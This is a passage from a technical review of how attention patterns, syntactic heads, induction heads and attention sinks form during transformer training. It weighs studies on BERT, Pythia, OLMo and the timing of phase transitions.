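The models described so far in this section have only one sparse pattern to learn per head. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* studies a task with several sparse patterns, in which each new token depends on the previous 12. In the main example, these 12 tokens form three groups of four, and the most recent group influences the next token most. The network has one layer with three heads.

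At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The network's predictions changed in the same order, first approaching those of a network that could see only four tokens back, then eight, and finally all 12.

Heads that begin with almost identical weights receive almost identical training signals, so they learn together at first. In a simplified model, small differences between heads provably grow at most exponentially. The time for which the heads are guaranteed to stay close is therefore proportional to ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial difference. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles this guaranteed time. In experiments where the heads' attention started out exactly identical, the network learned only the first pattern.

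A head that has settled on one pattern is also slow to leave it. The softmax makes the training signal for an attention weight α proportional to α(1 − α), which is 0.25 when α is 0.5 but about 0.01 when α is 0.99. In the simplified model, when a head switches patterns, its value matrix (part of its OV circuit) starts to change while the head still attends to the old tokens. This adds an unhelpful term to the output, which the other heads learn to cancel. The researchers found the same cancellation in a small transformer. It might be an early sign that a head is about to switch patterns, though they didn't test it as a predictor.

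The theory predicts the order of the patterns better than their timing. The stages were further apart when the groups differed more in influence. When all three groups had equal influence, the network learned one of them first by chance and then the other two together.

Networks trained on smaller datasets went through fewer stages, and with 600 samples the network gave almost no attention to the third group. So the size of the training set helps determine which patterns a network learns at all, as in the theory of Lavie and colleagues. But the experiments don't show whether each additional pattern appears through a phase transition in the strict sense or a smooth crossover.

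### Two stages of order L and L²

Muşat and colleagues proved that the output part of their simplified induction circuit forms in a time proportional to the context length L, and that the two attention patterns form in a time proportional to L². Lavie and colleagues describe these as two stages and say they correspond to the uniform and copy stages in their own theory.

The comparison is broadly plausible. An output layer can learn to use an average over the context before the attention patterns develop, and more selective attention comes later. But Muşat and colleagues measured training time, whereas Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of data. Lavie and colleagues also call Muşat and colleagues' transformer linear, although its attention layers use softmax. In Lavie and colleagues' own theory, a softmax head has no separate transition to uniform attention. The early stage of order L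 is better understood as the output layer learning while attention stays roughly uniform.

The quadratic time agrees fairly well with the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues. According to the proof, doubling the number of pairs should make the wait four times as long, and in their transformers it became 4.8 times as long. But they report that the two attention layers learned their patterns at the same time, whereas in the proof, matching forms before attention to the previous token. Both take time of order L², so the gap could be hard to see in a plot.

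Lavie and colleagues point out that such timescales can't show whether a change is a phase transition. A jump and a smooth crossover could both take time proportional to L².

### Does a first-order transition come without warning?

Before a second-order transition, the landscape flattens around its lowest point, so the order parameter fluctuates more. Researchers could in principle detect this by sampling networks close to the critical amount of data. A first-order transition doesn't require this flattening. Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In an appendix, they make the weaker claim that the order parameter need not show a smooth precursor.

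The weaker claim is easier to defend, because even their own formula implies a small precursor. In the rough calculation above, a softmax head with weak copying gives the previous token 4.2 per cent of its attention after training on 100 sequences, 4.7 per cent after 200 and 5.7 per cent after 275, compared with 4 per cent under uniform attention. Averaging over many positions might make this drift measurable, but a researcher couldn't use it to predict the size of the jump without already knowing the formula.

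Several studies have measured attention during a plateau, but they differ in the type of attention and in what they varied:

| Study | Attention | What varied | Change before the drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues | Softmax | Amount of data | No precursor, according to the paper |
| Lavie and colleagues | Linear | Amount of data | Uniform attention, then a gradual shift to copying |
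| Gopalani and Hu | Linear | Training step | Attention to the required tokens rose while the loss was almost flat |
| Zucchet and colleagues (small model) | Softmax | Training time | The weights began to learn, then attention |
| *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* | Softmax | Training step | None visible; attention and loss changed in the same window |

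Gopalani and Hu measured the gradual change in moving-window sums with linear attention, for which the theory of Lavie and colleagues also predicts gradual change. This isn't strong support for the theory, though, because the theory describes how finished networks differ when trained on different amounts of data, while Gopalani and Hu followed a single network through online training.

The small model of Zucchet and colleagues is a better counterexample to the broader claim of unpredictability. It uses softmax, and both its weights and its attention scores change smoothly before the loss drops. These changes happen over training time, so they don't refute the theory of a first-order transition in the amount of data. But they do mean that researchers could see a change coming within a training run even if that theory is correct.

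Whether they see it depends on what they measure. In that model with 512 tokens, when the relevant token's score is almost two-thirds of the way to the value that would give it half the attention, it still gets less than 10 per cent. A plot of the attention weights alone could therefore miss the steady rise in the scores. This may be why the softmax experiments in the last row of the table show no early change.

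Researchers could test this by training softmax networks on the copy task with datasets just below and just above the critical size, and recording the attention scores and output weights at every step. If these measurements diverged between the two groups well before the loss dropped in the networks with more data, they would give a usable warning of the drop. Another test would start with networks that already have a fully formed copy head and train them on slightly less data than a new network needs to learn the task. If the head persisted at some dataset sizes where a new network never learned to copy, that would be direct evidence of two competing minima.

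## Do heads form suddenly in larger language models?

Some attention patterns in language models form within a brief part of training, even though the loss usually falls smoothly. A language model learns grammar, facts, repetition and much else from the same text, so a change in its loss has more possible causes than a change in the accuracy of a small transformer trained on one task. The evidence comes from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The patterns appear early, before a model could have memorised its training text, so the setting resembles online training more than grokking.

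### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, followed the training of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In "the old dog chased cats", grammar links "old" to "dog" and "cats" to "chased". A trained BERT often has one head that links adjectives to their nouns, another that links objects to their verbs, and so on. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They pick the best head for each type of link and calculate

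attachment score = (words whose strongest attention link leads to their grammatical parent) / (all words)

To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing yields 50 per cent. They dated each change to the step t where the curve f bends upward most sharply:

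[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In all three runs, the attachment score rose sharply at around step 20,000 (about 2.6 billion tokens), as the loss began to fall steeply. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply. Both changes were still sharp under continuous measures.

To test the link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

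new loss = prediction loss + λ · (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

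When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither the spike nor the later upturn in BLiMP accuracy clearly appeared. This supports a causal link, but it doesn't show that syntactic attention is necessary for grammar. The model's accuracy of 0.67 is well above guessing, and Chen and colleagues concede that the model represents some grammar in other ways.

The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Some of the damage could therefore come from weaker attention to neighbouring words. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related pattern might be the cause.

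Among 25 separately trained BERT models, those with higher attachment scores did not tend to be better at grammar. This doesn't contradict the experiment. If all 25 models developed syntactic heads, comparing them can't show what happens to a model without any.

### What changes after the heads form

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) define the transition by specialised heads and date it to the first checkpoint where a score for those heads crosses a threshold. They use the attachment score for syntactic heads and a separate score for induction heads. They then compare this date with how well the model predicts human reading times.

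People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. A language model's estimate of how unexpected a word is, its surprisal, is

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

Aoyama and Wilcox measured how much better a statistical model predicts reading times when it includes a language model's surprisal. Earlier research had found that this improvement peaks at about 2 billion training tokens and then shrinks, although the language model keeps getting better at predicting text. To test whether the number of tokens mattered, Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. This changed when the heads formed, to around 64 million tokens in some models, and the peak moved with it. The match held for three of four reading-time datasets, and the exception, MECO, has known data problems.

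Here the heads form as performance gets worse, so someone looking only for a jump in accuracy would miss their formation.

It is less clear that the heads cause the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time from five models at five checkpoints. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, removing heads with high induction scores improved the fit to one collection of reading times, but none of the 200 correlations from the removal experiments stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. They then penalised the specialised attention patterns during training. Penalising syntactic attention usually led to a better final fit than ordinary training, while penalising copying gave mixed results.

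Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards. That may be so, but the penalties also made the models worse at grammar or at using earlier text, and weaker models often fit reading times better. One-layer models can't form induction heads, yet their fit to reading times also began to decline, so induction heads can't be the whole explanation.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

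If batch size moves the transition, one might be able to predict the date from the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did this for 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the token that had followed it in the first. The score of the best head stays flat, rises quickly and levels off. They fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the end of the flat part as the date:

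updates before induction heads emerge = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling B makes the heads form after 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more tokens.

For six settings, Aoyama and colleagues trained three models each. The equation gives roughly the right dates:

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Predicted updates | Observed updates (average) |
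|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the equation's accuracy. Both numbers are the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, which range from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate strongly even if the equation predicted updates poorly. In a better test, the equation was fitted to 80 per cent of the models and used to predict the number of updates for the rest. It explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation, which is still very good for an equation that uses two settings known before training starts.

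Model size made no significant difference to when the heads formed. But the confidence interval is wide enough that, with the same batch size and sequence length, the largest model could take anywhere from just over half as long to almost twice as long as the smallest to form its heads. Extending the result to much larger models is a reasonable guess.

For the Pythia models, the equation predicts emergence after about 400 updates, or just under 0.9 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox place Pythia's transition at about 2 billion tokens. At least part of the difference arises because Aoyama and Wilcox date the transition to when the score crosses a threshold, while Aoyama and colleagues date it to when the score starts to rise.

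How suddenly induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on natural text, varying the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. With fewer such passages, the heads emerged at about the same time but strengthened more slowly. Models limited to 4, 8 or 16 tokens of context never formed induction heads.

In another experiment, they generated text with controlled amounts of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "red blue green red blue red pink", three of the seven tokens are repeats, and only one of them, the second "red", is followed by the same token as before, so frequency is 3/7 and reliability is 1/3. According to a curve fitted to 60 models, the best head reaches a score of one half at a reliability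 of about 0.37 when frequency is 0.1, and at about 0.20 when frequency is 0.5.

This dependence on the data might be a phase transition in the strict sense, but the fitted curve is smooth, and a grid of 60 models is too coarse to show whether the boundary is sharp.

### Induction heads and first-token attention

Many heads in trained language models, called attention sinks, give much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, June 2026), a single-author preprint, compares when attention sinks and induction heads appear in three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

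There was one training run per model. The preprint says it covers 30 checkpoints, ten per model, but its list contains only 26. For induction heads, Xu again uses an attention ratio of 50 as the threshold. For first-token heads the threshold is 30, and the first token must also be the head's strongest preference among the patterns tested. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first checkpoint that meets each condition:

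| Model | Three induction heads | 10% of heads favour the first token | 50% of heads favour the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than first-token attention. However, this compares when three induction heads have formed, about 1 per cent of the heads in each model, with when half of all heads favour the first token. If the threshold for first-token attention is lowered to 10 per cent of heads, the ratio is still 11 in OLMo but only 2 in OLMoE. OLMoE already had about nine first-token heads at 20 billion tokens, its earliest public checkpoint, and its induction heads may have formed well before that. The data show that first-token attention keeps spreading long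 after induction heads exist, so the two are separate developments, but not that first-token attention always begins much later.

The preprint also reports that the share of first-token heads in OLMo jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In Pythia and OLMoE, the share rose gradually.

Much of this contrast comes from the logarithmic spacing of the checkpoints. OLMo's jump was 63 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, or 0.43 points per billion. OLMoE's supposed ramp was slightly steeper, gaining 39 points between 20 and 104 billion tokens, or 0.46 per billion. OLMo's change may have been much faster somewhere between its two checkpoints, but the preprint has no measurements there.

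These checkpoints are also too far apart to show whether the induction heads formed suddenly. In Pythia, the strongest head had an attention ratio of 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, with no checkpoint in between.

The induction heads also changed after they first appeared. Xu compared the heads that passed the threshold when induction heads first appeared with those that passed it at the end of training. In each model, only about a third of the heads that passed at either time passed at both. Three of Pythia's early induction heads later came to attend to the first token, and removing them from the finished model did no harm. One of OLMoE's early heads came to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, which helps with induction. Removing it still lowered the score by 3.1 percentage points on a test where the intact model scored only about 4 to 5 per cent.

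In both Pythia and OLMoE, at least one of the final induction heads formed well after the first ones, so tracking only the finished model's heads could make the circuit seem to form later than it did.

### Why one accuracy curve is a poor clock

Even a test designed for a single circuit can detect it late. Aoyama and colleagues measured recall of repeated tokens by accuracy and by average rank. Accuracy counts a prediction only if the right token ranks first, while the average rank also improves when that token moves from last place to second. A rough calculation from their fitted equations, with 16 sequences of 128 tokens per batch, suggests that the average rank starts to improve after about 9,000 updates and the attention score starts to rise after about 10,400, but accuracy starts to rise only after about 48,000.

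Most of that delay therefore seems to come from how answers are scored for accuracy. The delay also varies with the training settings, so subtracting a constant would not correct for it. At Pythia's settings, the same equations predict the change in attention at about 410 updates and the change in accuracy at about 450, a gap well within the error of the fits.

General benchmarks add a further problem because they average over many skills. BLiMP consists of 67 tests. If a new circuit raised accuracy on one test from 50 to 100 per cent, the overall score would rise by only 0.75 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Changes can also cancel out in the average. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on most BLiMP tests improved at the later upturn in grammatical ability, but accuracy on some had fallen when the syntactic heads formed.

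Because the loss is an average, a single drop in it may combine changes in several circuits. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, BERT learned to use contexts of different lengths in separate jumps, starting with the longest, while the validation loss declined smoothly. In the ordinary model, the jumps for all context lengths seemed to happen at the same time, perhaps only because the researchers had saved fewer checkpoints at that stage.

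Public checkpoints are often too sparse to distinguish sudden from gradual head formation. Five BERT runs include intermediate checkpoints, but the attachment score had already spiked and levelled off by step 20,000. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens, while the equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start forming before 1 billion tokens at that model's batch size. Aoyama and colleagues, like Aoyama and Wilcox, relied on Pythia for their larger models because neither team knew of another suitable model family with early enough checkpoints.
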